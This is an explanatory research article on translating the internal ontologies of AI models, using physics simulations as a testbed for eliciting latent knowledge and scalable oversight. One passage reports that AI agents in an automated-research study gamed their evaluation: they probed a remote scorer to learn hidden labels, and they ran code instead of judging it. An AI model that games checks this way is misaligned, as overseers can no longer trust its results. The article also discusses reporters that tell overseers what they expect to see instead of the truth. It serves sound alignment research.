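# Physics as a testbed for translating the ontologies of superhuman models

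## What is the problem of translating a model's ontology?

In AI research, an ontology is the set of things and quantities that a person or model uses to represent the world. A doctor's ontology contains organs, infections and fevers. A physicist could in principle describe the same patient as a very large number of atoms. The question "does she have a fever?" has an answer under either description, but to answer it from the atomic one, somebody first has to translate between the ontologies by working out which facts about atoms amount to a fever.

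AI systems learn their ontologies from data, and nobody writes those ontologies down. A system that predicts or plans better than people do may represent the world in quantities that people have no words for. Its overseer is the person, or the people and tools together, who must judge what the model knows or plans. When the model's ontology has no simple correspondence with the overseer's, the overseer faces an ontology mismatch and must either translate between the two or find a way to check the model without translating.

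Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the constants in this arithmetic a little at a time until the outputs fit the training examples. The numbers a network computes between input and output are called its activations. They contain everything the network represents about its input, but they have no labels. Saying that a network "knows" a fact means that the information is somewhere in its activations and affects its output.

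### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building that protects a diamond. It has cameras and many actuators, which are devices a computer can use to act on the building. An AI system runs the actuators because no person knows how to use them well enough to stop a sophisticated thief.

The system's core is a predictor, a network that takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the video the cameras would record next. A search procedure tries many action sequences, and the system carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow step by step, so people judge them by the predicted video alone.

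A predicted video can look good even if the diamond is stolen. If a plan lets the thief take the diamond but leaves a picture of it in front of the camera, the predicted video may be identical to the one for a plan that keeps the thief out. But a predictor that gets the video right in the first case must somehow have represented the picture, since otherwise it had no basis for predicting what the camera would show.

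More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, partly because a capable enough system might find plans that fool every sensor, and partly because they do not want the owner to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it. They would rather get this information from the predictor. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when the overseer cannot see it in the model's observations.

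The obvious first attempt is to add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's activations and answers human questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Engineers would build it by fine-tuning, which means training the existing network further on a new task, here using videos paired with people's answers. But people can answer reliably only in easy cases, such as when a weak AI ran the vault and made clumsy attempts at tampering.

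Two different reporters fit such examples perfectly. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables whose arrows show which variables depend on which. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The human's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". A direct translator answers according to what the predictor internally represents. It goes through the points, finds the diamond, and checks which of the human's values covers that point. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

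Their answers to the question about the pedestal compare as follows.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and props up a crooked picture | An obvious picture | No | No | No |
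| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect picture | The diamond | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

Training can use the first three rows, where both reporters agree with the labels. The training procedure measures only how well the answers fit the labels, so it has no basis for preferring either reporter. If the labellers make a few mistakes, it favours the human simulator, which reproduces the mistakes and so fits the labels better than the direct translator does. The reporters differ in the last row, but the labellers are fooled there. An owner who ended up with the human simulator would again be rewarding plans that deceive the camera.

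Much of the report describes attempts to enlarge the set of cases that people can label. One person could devise thefts and label them while others watch. AI assistants could speed up science until people understood the tricks that a superhuman guard might use. Each time, a reporter that simulates the better-informed human also fits the new labels. At the extreme, people could adopt whatever model of the world predicts the videos best. But that model's ontology may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so a person who adopted it could predict the video very well and still not know how to label the question about the pedestal.

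Christiano and colleagues call the task of finding how such a model corresponds to the human one ontology identification. In 2021 they could not tell whether it made up 5% or 50% of the remaining ELK problem. They concede that they have no precise account of the correspondence or of why one should exist, but they can construct cases where the right translation is clear. One is a thought experiment about gliders, which are moving patterns in a simple grid world called the Game of Life.

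A theorem now supports the worry about the two reporters. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the one that an agent's own model of the world makes most probable, so an honest answer can be false if the agent is mistaken. The paper considers training that rewards answers according to an evaluator's best judgement and has no preference among agents that perform equally well. If the evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable pattern during training, every fully capable agent it produces is a simulator of the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances, training may still produce the simulator.

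This result concerns guarantees and does not measure how often training would go wrong in practice. It covers only strategies that judge an agent by its behaviour, which is one reason to want methods that examine the activations. Friedl and colleagues also make the overseer's task easier by assuming that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, which excludes ontology mismatch. They close by asking what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that maps to nothing in the agent's model.

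### The diamond maximizer

An older puzzle, also about diamonds, concerns giving a model a goal. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment, describes a program whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This deliberately silly goal was chosen because diamond has a crisp definition, carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, so the puzzle avoids the difficulty of defining something like human welfare.

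Suppose that the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. The program models the world as a collection of atoms and represents each carbon atom as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms to which it bonds. The goal is then easy to write as a count of the type-6 objects whose list consists of exactly four other type-6 objects. Later, the program takes in new experimental results and replaces its model with one made of nuclei and electrons. The new model contains no type-6 objects, so the count is zero however much diamond there is.

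A person in this position would say that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and carry on as before. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding but doesn't offer even a candidate formula for it. Forbidding the program to change its physics does not help. If it may consider only worlds made of classical atoms, the simplest such world that fits the results of quantum experiments contains an enormous computer, itself made of atoms. This computer simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the program's camera. The program would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside that computer.

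Even the common-sense rebinding leaves a choice to whoever translates the goal. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons. A goal written in terms of atoms alone doesn't specify whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, because the people who wrote it had no notion of a neutron.

The idea goes back at least to de Blanc (2011), *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, which gives the example of an agent that must keep part of a room at a certain temperature. The agent's goal is defined in terms of the movement of atoms, but it then adopts a quantum ontology in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all. De Blanc also worked out a translation for a much smaller case, in which an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four cells, then discovers that the corridor has five.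 De Blanc's program searched for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that would let either model replace the other when predicting what the agent would see and where a step would take it. The best result of ten runs matched the ends of one corridor with the ends of the other and divided the middle cell of the five about equally between the two inner cells of the four. Under this translation, the agent's goal was still to reach the right-hand end.

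De Blanc described the method as ad hoc, and it was far too slow for large ontologies. But it gives a concrete idea of a translation as a map from the states of one model to the states of another. We can judge the map by whether the two models' predictions match under it.

The move from atoms to nuclei is a discovery in physics. According to Arbital, a more mundane version of the problem is likely to arise long before that, when a model finds a more efficient way to represent the same diamonds. The physics would be unchanged, but a programmer who had known which numbers represented carbon would have to identify them again.

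### One spring, written three ways

Physicists have long stated the same content in different forms. For example, the teaching notebook *Introduction to classical mechanics* gives three treatments of a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at a distance x from its resting point.

Newton's form deals in forces. The spring pulls the mass back with a force −kx, and mass times acceleration equals force:

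m d²x/dt² = −kx

Hamilton's form deals in energy. It describes the state by the position x and the momentum p, which here equals mass times velocity, and starts from the total energy H:

H = p²/(2m) + kx²/2

Two rules then give the motion. The symbol ∂H/∂p stands for the rate at which H changes when p changes and x stays fixed.

dx/dt = ∂H/∂p = p/m

dp/dt = −∂H/∂x = −kx

Lagrange's form starts from the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, as a function of position and velocity v:

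L = mv²/2 − kx²/2

and obtains the motion from a single rule, the Euler–Lagrange equation:

d/dt(∂L/∂v) − ∂L/∂x = 0

For the spring, ∂L/∂v is mv and ∂L/∂x is −kx, so the rule becomes m dv/dt = −kx, which is Newton's equation. Differentiating the first of Hamilton's two equations and substituting the second gives the same equation in the form d²x/dt² = −kx/m.

For example, suppose a mass of 2 on a spring of stiffness 2 starts at x = 1 with velocity 0.5. Newton's equation gives an acceleration of −1. In Hamilton's form, the momentum starts at 1 and is falling at a rate of 2, which for a mass of 2 is also an acceleration of −1. Lagrange's rule gives the same result. But the forms use different quantities. H stays at 1.25 as the mass oscillates, while L starts at −0.75 and changes over time.

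These formulations are equivalent, meaning that they state a theory in different mathematical forms but yield the same predictions. *31 Lectures on Geometric Mechanics* (2024) proves the equivalence for any number of particles whose forces derive from a potential energy. There is dispute about whether the three are also the same theory in some deeper sense. Weatherall's *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (2018) notes that philosophers often consider identical predictions necessary for this, but only sometimes sufficient. *Quantum mechanics in configuration space in context* (2026) argues that Newton's form represents the underlying particles more directly than Hamilton's. The difference can matter to working physicists too. In his 1965 Nobel lecture, Richard Feynman remarked that theories with identical predictions are "not psychologically identical" to someone looking for new laws, because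 each suggests different changes.

An encoding is a narrower thing than a formulation. It is the particular set of variables in which a network stores a physical state or law. One network that predicts the spring might have activations that track x and v. Another, equally accurate, might track their sum and their difference, u = x + v and w = x − v. With the numbers above, the law in these variables reads

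du/dt = −w

dw/dt = u

and there is no position, velocity or force to be seen in it. No physicist would add a position to a velocity, since the units differ, but a network handles bare numbers. Getting back to familiar terms is easy once somebody has spotted the trick: x is half of u + w, and v is half of u − w. In a real network the same information may lie scattered over hundreds of activations, and nothing guarantees that simple sums will recover it.

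Linear probes and symbolic regression are two tools for this kind of work. A linear probe is a linear function (a weighted sum plus a constant) that a researcher fits to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. The recipe for x just given is a very small example. Symbolic regression is a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. From a table of this spring's positions and accelerations, it should return "acceleration = −x". A researcher must decide what to look for before fitting a probe. Symbolic regression doesn't require knowing the law in advance, but the researcher must still choose which quantities to include in the table.

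Shared names can also mislead. If the spring has friction, with a drag of γ times the velocity, Newton's equation only gains a term, −γv. To get the same motion in Lagrange's form, the notebook multiplies L by a factor that grows with time, e^(γt/m). Hamilton's momentum p then equals mv times the same factor. For a mass of 2 and a drag coefficient of 1, p is about 148 times mv after ten seconds. A researcher who found p in a network's activations and reported it as "the momentum" would have identified Hamilton's variable correctly but misled anyone who took the word in Newton's sense, as mv.

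In the spring example, the experimenter would notice such an error because they know the law and can convert between its forms. Physics thus provides a ground truth, a correct answer to check a proposed translation against. The vault's owner has no such answer in the cases that matter.

The value of this advantage depends partly on what mismatches with future models will look like. Christiano and colleagues call a deep change in physics the standard example of an ontology mismatch and a useful source of simplified cases, but they do not think it very likely, and they suspect that translation would be relatively easy there. They worry far more about messy mismatches, in which a model's inner workings may not resemble anything a person would recognise as an abstraction. By contrast, *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay from a student fellowship at the University of Chicago, argues that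 advanced systems will probably keep something close to our concepts of dogs and tables, but will probably invent exotic physics and mathematics.

Some researchers doubt that a translation has to exist. If one does, an overseer will have to recognise it without a known correct answer to check it against. The question is whether learning to recognise correct physics in an unfamiliar encoding is useful practice for doing so.

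## How would a rehearsal on physics work?

A rehearsal would put someone in the position of the vault's owner, but with a physical system in place of the vault and an experimenter who knows what is really going on. It has six steps:

1. Simulate a system whose law the experimenter knows. The simulation plays the part of the building and everything that happens inside it.
2. Record the system through a limited sensor, the counterpart of the vault's camera.
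3. Train a predictor on the recordings until it forecasts the sensor's readings well. Nobody gives it any information about what lies behind the readings.
4. Ask people who see only the readings a question about the system, and keep their answers for cases simple enough that they get it right. These labels correspond to the clumsy thefts that anyone can spot on video.
5. Obtain a reporter, either by training one on the labels or by examining the predictor's activations and working out a formula that answers the question.
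6. Put the same question to the reporter in cases where people would get it wrong, and mark its answers against the simulation.

The vault's owner can't carry out the last step, so the experimenter has to keep the marks out of steps 4 and 5. Adjusting a reporter in response to its marks would use information that the owner won't have. The experimenter should also check that the predictor is accurate in the cases used for marking. A direct translator passes on the predictor's mistakes, so without this check a bad mark could result from an error in the predictor rather than a fault in the reporter.

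### A spring and a camera

A spring is small enough to work through by hand. Take a mass of 1 on a spring of stiffness 1, and suppose that the predictor stores its state as the energy E and the phase φ, an angle that tells how far through its cycle the mass is. The position is then

x = √(2E) · cos φ

The energy stays constant, and the phase grows by one radian (about 57 degrees) per unit of time, so a full cycle takes about 6.28 units.

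The camera covers only positions between −1 and 1. When the mass moves past either limit, the reading stays at that limit. People answer the question "Where is the mass?" by giving the camera's reading. The experimenter collects labels only where the energy E is at most 0.5. At these energies the mass never leaves the camera's range, so every label is correct.

A direct translator computes √(2E) · cos φ from the stored numbers. The human simulator is a camera copier here, because a person who saw only the camera would repeat its reading. The two agree on every labelled case. At E = 2 and φ = 0, the mass is at 2 in the simulation. The direct translator outputs 2, but the copier outputs 1. At this energy, the mass swings out to 2 on either side, and the camera is saturated (stuck at a limit) whenever the mass is more than 1 from the centre, so the copier is wrong for two thirds of each cycle.

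To forecast the camera's readings, the predictor needs the mass's energy, or something equivalent, as well as the current reading. At φ = 0, the camera reads 1 for both a mass with E = 0.5 and a mass with E = 2. About 1.05 time units later, the reading for the first has fallen to 0.5, while the reading for the second is still 1 and about to fall. The predictor can work out the energy from earlier readings, because a mass with more energy crosses the camera's range faster. So the true position can be recovered from the predictor's activations even while the camera's reading is stuck, much as the vault's predictor must somehow represent the picture propped in front of the lens.

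Collecting more labels from the same people would do harm, because they would write 1 at E = 2 and φ = 0, and training would then penalise the reporter that answers 2.

### Which reporter would training find?

The labels don't determine which reporter training produces, so the outcome depends on what else the training procedure favours. One such factor may be simplicity. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complex reporters. They reasoned that a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while a direct translator needs only a definition for each human concept. In the spring example, which reporter this penalty favours depends on the encoding.

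| Numbers the predictor stores | Direct translator | Camera copier | Simpler reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and φ | √(2E) · cos φ | √(2E) · cos φ, cut off at −1 and 1 | Direct translator |
| E, φ and the predicted reading | √(2E) · cos φ | The stored reading | Camera copier |
| x and velocity | x | x, cut off at −1 and 1 | Direct translator |
| x, velocity and the predicted reading | x | The stored reading | Neither |

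All four predictors could make identical forecasts, so nobody could tell from their performance which reporter a preference for simplicity would select. The rows with a stored reading are probably the normal case, because the reading is the predictor's output and the predictor has to compute it somewhere. Size also matters, because if the predictor tracked the mass as a million atoms, a direct translator would have to average a million positions, while the copier would still look up one number. Christiano and colleagues rejected the complexity penalty for much the same reason, since translation may get harder as the predictor grows, but imitating a person does not.

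They also considered a penalty for relying on values that the predictor computes late. This works well on the spring because it penalizes using the stored reading, and without that reading the copier has to do everything the direct translator does and also cut off the result. But they found that the penalty fails if a robber first rigs the camera to always show the diamond and decides only later whether to steal it. What people will believe is then settled before the diamond's fate is, so a human simulator can stop reading the predictor's computation sooner than a direct translator can. The spring has no counterpart to this robber when the labels only go up to E = 0.5, because the reading and the position are the same number in every labelled case. A method that works on the spring can therefore still fail in the vault.

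Failing on the spring is more informative. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a contest for ways to obtain an honest reporter drew 197 proposals. Some of them can be tried on the spring with pencil and paper. One prize-winning idea was to penalise reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes only a little. It was inspired by an example in which a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt. Once the screen goes up between two frames, a human simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe", although the theft has hardly changed. On the spring the penalty backfires, at least in this simple form. It favours the copier over the direct translator, because the direct translator's answer keeps changing as the mass travels from 1 out to 2 and back, while the copier's stays at 1.

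The opposite idea, rewarding answers that vary between cases that look alike on camera, does separate the two reporters. At φ = 0 the energies 2 and 4.5 both give a reading of 1, though the mass is at 2 in the first case and at 3 in the second. However, a third reporter can earn the same reward by answering 1 plus some arbitrary amount computed from the digits of E whenever the reading sticks at 1. Its answers would vary and fit everything the camera shows, but they would still be wrong. The Alignment Research Center rejected this family of proposals for that reason.

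### Sandwiching

The idea of practising oversight where somebody else knows the answers predates the physics version. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed choosing a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group would try to get the model to perform as well as the more capable group could. One example was medical advice from GPT-3, a language model that had been trained on far more text about illness than any layperson has read but would readily imitate a random internet user. The approach is called "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

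Cotra thought that games such as Go made poor practice. A Go program gets an exact signal, the win or the loss, and enough training on this signal alone can bring out the program's full ability. The same objection could apply to physics, since the simulation can supply the correct position for any number of cases, and training a reporter on those would be no achievement. The rehearsal is difficult only because the experimenter withholds these answers. Cotra wanted a similar rule for sandwiching and, in the discussion below the post, endorsed keeping the experts and their data out of training completely.

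The first test of the idea relaxed this rule. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people multiple-choice questions and a chat assistant that was often wrong. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others were about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit. On the exam questions, people working alone got 57% right, the model at its best got 66%, and people using the model got 75%. On the stories, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%. Published estimates of expert accuracy were 90% on the exam questions and 93.5% on the stories.

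So the participants got more out of the model than it produced alone, but they did not always know when they had succeeded. When their pooled vote on an exam question reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time. An overseer without an answer key could not have discovered this overconfidence. Bowman and colleagues also showed participants the correct answer after each question. They list this as a limitation, because real overseers must judge for themselves when a method has become reliable. Seeing the answers probably had little effect on accuracy, since participants improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of their work.

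Researchers still use sandwiching, as in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), where people ask a model to write software that they couldn't check themselves. But the answers in sandwiching come from human experts, so they use concepts that some people already have. Bowman and colleagues' participants could also only talk to the model. A physics rehearsal lets the overseer look inside the predictor, and lets the experimenter pick a predictor whose encoding no person would use.

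### Weak-to-strong generalization

A second precedent replaces the human overseer with a small model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first trained a weak model on correct answers. They then trained a much stronger model on the weak model's answers, mistakes included. Finally, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to see what it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

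(strong model with weak supervision − weak model) / (strong model with correct answers − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% when trained on correct answers and 70% when trained on the weak model's answers, the gap recovered is 0.5. It would be 0 for a strong model that just copied the weak one. On the spring at E = 2, it would be 0 for the camera copier and 1 for the direct translator.

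The students usually outperformed their supervisors. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for keeping its confident answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels, raised this to nearly 80%. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

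Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some of the errors. When the student was far stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy on chatbot replies often rose early in training, then fell as it fitted the weak labels more closely. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak required correct answers, and Burns and colleagues rightly call using them cheating. Larger students copied fewer of the errors, which is encouraging.

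It may also be misleading, for two reasons that Burns and colleagues list among the differences between their experiment and the real problem. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, whereas the strong students had never learned to predict small models, so copying the supervisor may have been unusually hard for them. The students had also been trained on a great deal of human writing, which probably included many of the test questions in some form. This leakage may have made their knowledge easier to draw out than knowledge that no person has ever written down.

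Physics gives an experimenter some control over both copying and leakage. In the spring example, copying is about as easy as possible because the supervisor's answer is the number the predictor outputs. The experimenter can make it harder by hiding that number from the reporter. Leakage can be limited by using a predictor that starts from random constants and receives only camera readings, since its training then includes no human statements about where a mass is. A language model trained on physics textbooks would lack this safeguard.

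One of Burns and colleagues' side experiments looks more like the spring than their main experiments do, because its labels were correct but covered only easy cases. They trained models on easy chess puzzles and tested them on puzzles of every difficulty. The models improved on average, but on the hard puzzles they did no better than before this training.

By 2026, researchers better understood when weak supervision works. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved under certain assumptions that a student can outperform its supervisor if pre-training has given it a good enough start, but that it then stops improving at a level set by the supervisor's bias. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students with weak supervision still perform worse than those trained on correct answers, and proposes learning which of the weak labels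 to trust. For the spring, this would mean discarding labels wherever the reading is at its limit, which would remove the errors but wouldn't rule out either reporter.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) connects these experiments to the direct translator and the human simulator. It argues that students tend not to learn a supervisor's random errors, but do learn its systematic ones when these are simple and following them is rewarded. A camera that always sticks at 1 makes such a systematic error. The paper proposes including a description of the evaluator with each training example, then describing a better evaluator when using the model. Harris and colleagues tested this on a model that judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was correct, under a reward that often favoured agreeing with wrong answers. The model accepted 48% of wrong answers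 after ordinary training and an average of 22% with their method, which worked in six of nine runs and failed in the other three. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept. A version for the spring would be easy to build. The student would train on labels from several cameras, each marked with its range, and then be asked for the reading of a camera with no limits.

The largest improvement came from automated research, but not all of the methods it produced transferred well, which is a warning for anyone building a rehearsal. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026) that two people spent seven days tuning existing methods on chat data and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 0.97. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model,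 the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

The agents also found ways around the test. Wen and colleagues had removed the correct labels from the agents' workspace, but a remote service scored each submission, so an agent could learn the correct label for a question by changing only that answer and watching whether the score rose. On a programming task, the student was supposed to judge whether code was correct, but agents ran the code instead.

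Both tricks would work on the spring. Someone with unlimited attempts at having answers marked could recover the true positions without looking inside the predictor. An agent that recognised the system as a spring could write a reporter that calculates the position from past readings and the textbook formula, which would get full marks without translating anything. To guard against this, an experimenter could include cases where the predictor is wrong about the energy. A direct translator would repeat the predictor's mistake, unlike a reporter that did its own physics.

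### Has anyone run the whole protocol?

A brief search of papers published since mid-2025 found no study that carries out all six steps on a physical system, but the search was too limited to rule one out.

The nearest match found for the protocol is *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026), which uses a simulated world where a robot pushes objects around. The objects look identical but differ in mass, in drag and in how stiffly they push back on contact. The study trains predictors that differ in which sensors they receive, which sensors they must forecast and how far ahead. It then fits linear probes to see whether each hidden property can be read from a predictor's activations, and tests whether the forecasts depend on that property. The choice of forecasting target affected which properties the probes could read. The study covers the simulation, the limited sensors, the predictor and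 part of the marking. It leaves open whether a reporter trained on the answers of people with a restricted view would report the mass or only what those people would have guessed. Other experiments have carried out further parts of the protocol, most often the search for a known law inside a trained network.

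## Can a known law be recognised in an unfamiliar encoding?

Since 2018, several groups have searched trained networks for a physical law they already knew. The task resembles recognising that u and w are the sum and difference of a spring's position and velocity, except that nobody deliberately chose the encoding. Most of these searches succeeded, but the results are less encouraging the more the researchers relied on their design of the network and on knowing what to look for.

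### SciNet's narrow channel

Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, built a network called SciNet with a bottleneck. An encoder reduces the observations to a few stored numbers. A decoder receives only these numbers and a question, such as where a pendulum will be at a certain time, and produces an answer. The stored numbers must therefore contain all the information about the system that the decoder needs, so a researcher can plot each one against textbook quantities.

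For a damped pendulum, the encoder received 50 positions covering five seconds and could store three numbers. Stiffness and friction varied from one pendulum to the next. After training, the typical error was below 2% of the pendulum's amplitude. One stored number depended almost linearly on the friction and another on the stiffness, while the third hardly varied. In a test with two colliding bodies, the single stored number tracked their total angular momentum.

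In the best-known test, SciNet received the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them for later weeks. The two numbers it stored were weighted sums of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, although its training data contained no observations from the Sun's position.

Much of the resemblance to Copernicus's discovery came from the experiment's design. Iten and colleagues allowed each stored number to change only by a constant amount each week. They also simulated circular orbits, on which a planet's angle around the Sun grows by the same amount every week. Any weighted sum of two such angles also changes by a constant amount, but Mars's angle as seen from Earth does not, because Mars sometimes appears to move backwards. The rule therefore excluded most other encodings. The design also helped in the pendulum test, where training favoured stored numbers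 that were independent of one another and the simulation varied stiffness and friction independently.

The 2019 review *Physicist's Journeys Through the AI World* warns that such techniques usually incorporate physicists' intuition, and so mainly test what a network can learn rather than whether it can produce a theory from scratch. The review presents SciNet as free of such constraints, which seems too generous in the planetary case. In *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, Li, Gu and Wu (2024) extended SciNet to learn its variables and a differential equation for them at the same time. They report that correct theories emerged on examples ranging from Copernicus to Schrödinger's wave mechanics. Learning an equation is less restrictive than adding a constant, but it still assumes that the law is a differential equation.

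Iten and colleagues interpreted their network by comparing its stored numbers with a parameterization they had already guessed. They concede that more complex systems may lead to entirely new representations, and that it remains hard for humans to gain insight from those.

### Messages that carry forces

Forces are harder to find than a pendulum's stiffness because a network trained only on motion is never given any forces. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) looked for them in a graph network, which treats particles as points joined by lines. For each pair of particles, one part of the network computes a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages arriving at each particle, and another part predicts the particle's acceleration from the sum.

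Under certain conditions, the messages have to be forces in disguise. Suppose two neighbours exert forces f₁ and f₂ on a particle and send it the messages e₁ and e₂. Ignore mass, so that acceleration equals total force, and let N be the function that turns the summed message into an acceleration for this particle. If the network is always right, then with both neighbours present

N(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂

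With only one neighbour present, N(e₁) = f₁ or N(e₂) = f₂. Substituting these gives

N(e₁ + e₂) = N(e₁) + N(e₂)

A continuous function that obeys this rule for all messages is linear. If a message also has as many components as the force, N can be inverted, so each message is a linear transformation of the force. In two dimensions, for example, one component of the message might be the sum of the horizontal and vertical forces and the other their difference.

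The last step fails if the network has extra components. A force f along a line needs only one number, but a network with two components could send f + g and g, where g is any quantity, and N could subtract the second from the first. The predictions would be perfect, but neither component would look like the force.

The experiments are consistent with this reasoning. Cranmer and colleagues simulated groups of four or eight particles and trained networks with different limits on their messages. For each network, they took the two or three message components that varied most, one for each dimension of space, and tried to reproduce them as linear combinations of the true forces. The scores below are R² values, the share of the variation each fit explains.

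| Simulation | 100 components, no limit | 2 or 3 components | 100 components, penalty on size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springs, two dimensions | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1/r² attraction, three dimensions | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 |
| Electric charges, two dimensions | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

In the spring simulation, the three networks had almost the same prediction error (0.047, 0.046 and 0.045), so it was impossible to tell from their predictions which ones contained recognisable forces.

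The force was probably present in the components despite the low scores in the first column, but the researchers didn't recognise it. The argument that N is linear applies to 100 components as well, so some weighted sum of all of them should give the force. The researchers looked only at the few that varied most.

Symbolic regression then turned the messages into formulas. For the springs, with Δx and Δy the separations between two particles and r their distance, one message component came out as

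0.60Δx + 1.36Δy − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

This is very nearly (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r), the force of a spring of natural length 1 with its horizontal and vertical components mixed in fixed proportions. The method recovered the law in all eight simulations with the narrow messages, in six of eight with the size penalty, and in none with unlimited messages. In one failure, the formula for a 1/r force switched between two constants depending on which particle was higher, an obvious error to anyone who knows the law.

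The network's design also determined which formulation of the law was recovered. Cranmer and colleagues built a second network that adds up energies and obtains the motion from Hamilton's equations. It was trained on the same simulations but yielded energies instead of forces. For the charges, symbolic regression correctly gave a potential energy proportional to q₁q₂/r.

They also tried a problem with no known law, predicting how much excess matter surrounds a clump of dark matter in a simulated universe. The extracted formula had an average error of 0.088, against 0.121 for one designed by hand. They then withheld the 20% of clumps with the largest excess from training. The network's error on these was 0.142, while the formula's was 0.089 after its constants were refitted to the training data. This is a success for a cosmologist, but the formula is not a direct translation of the network,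 because it doesn't repeat the network's mistakes. It would mislead an overseer who took it as a report of what the network would predict.

### Variables without names

A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Four numbers describe its state: the angle and angular velocity of each arm. In *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) tried to find such variables from video alone, without assuming they were already known. According to Columbia Engineering (2022), where most of the work took place, their program estimated that the double pendulum needed 4.7 variables, which the researchers considered close enough to four.

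They then tried to work out what the variables were. Two loosely matched the angles of the arms. They compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations of known quantities, but nothing matched well. The program made good predictions, so the researchers were confident that its four variables were a valid set, even though they couldn't identify two of them.

Each time they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but not the same variables. This is to be expected, because if four numbers describe the state, any reversible mixture of them describes it equally well. For the same reason, comparing one variable with one quantity at a time can fail. In the spring example, u depends equally on position and velocity, so it matches neither. A researcher can instead compute each known quantity from all the variables together, but the individual variables still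 have no names.

Later work made the variables easier to recognise by changing how the network trains. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) describes the variables from the unconstrained approach as highly disorganised and adds a smoothness constraint. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) also favours variables that change continuously, whereas the earlier ones jump mid-video. Its method estimated 4.02 variables for the double pendulum, compared with 3.52 for the earlier method. For a pendulum with a stretchy arm, which needs six, the estimates were 6.00 and 4.46.

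An overseer who controls the training could use such constraints, but this would produce a different network rather than translate an existing one. The overseer would also have to know something about the answer already, in this case that the human variables change smoothly. Chen's program found eight variables for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire, and nobody has a standard set to compare those with.

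### An oscillator in a transformer

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, looked for a method of calculation as well as a set of variables. They trained 25 small transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, on the motion of a mass on a frictionless spring. Given a series of position and velocity pairs at equal time steps, the network had to predict the next pair. The spring's frequency ω and the time step Δt varied from series to series, so the network had to infer their effect from the earlier pairs.

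If s stands for the pair (x, v), the spring's law is ds/dt = As, where A is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−ω², 0). The researchers listed three standard ways to calculate the next state. Each uses an intermediate, a quantity that is neither an input nor an output.

| Method | How it finds the next state | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | A weighted sum of several states and their rates of change | AΔt |
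| Taylor expansion | s + AΔt·s + (AΔt)²·s/2 + …, cut off after some term | Powers of AΔt |
| Matrix exponential | e^(AΔt)·s, the same sum continued forever | e^(AΔt) |

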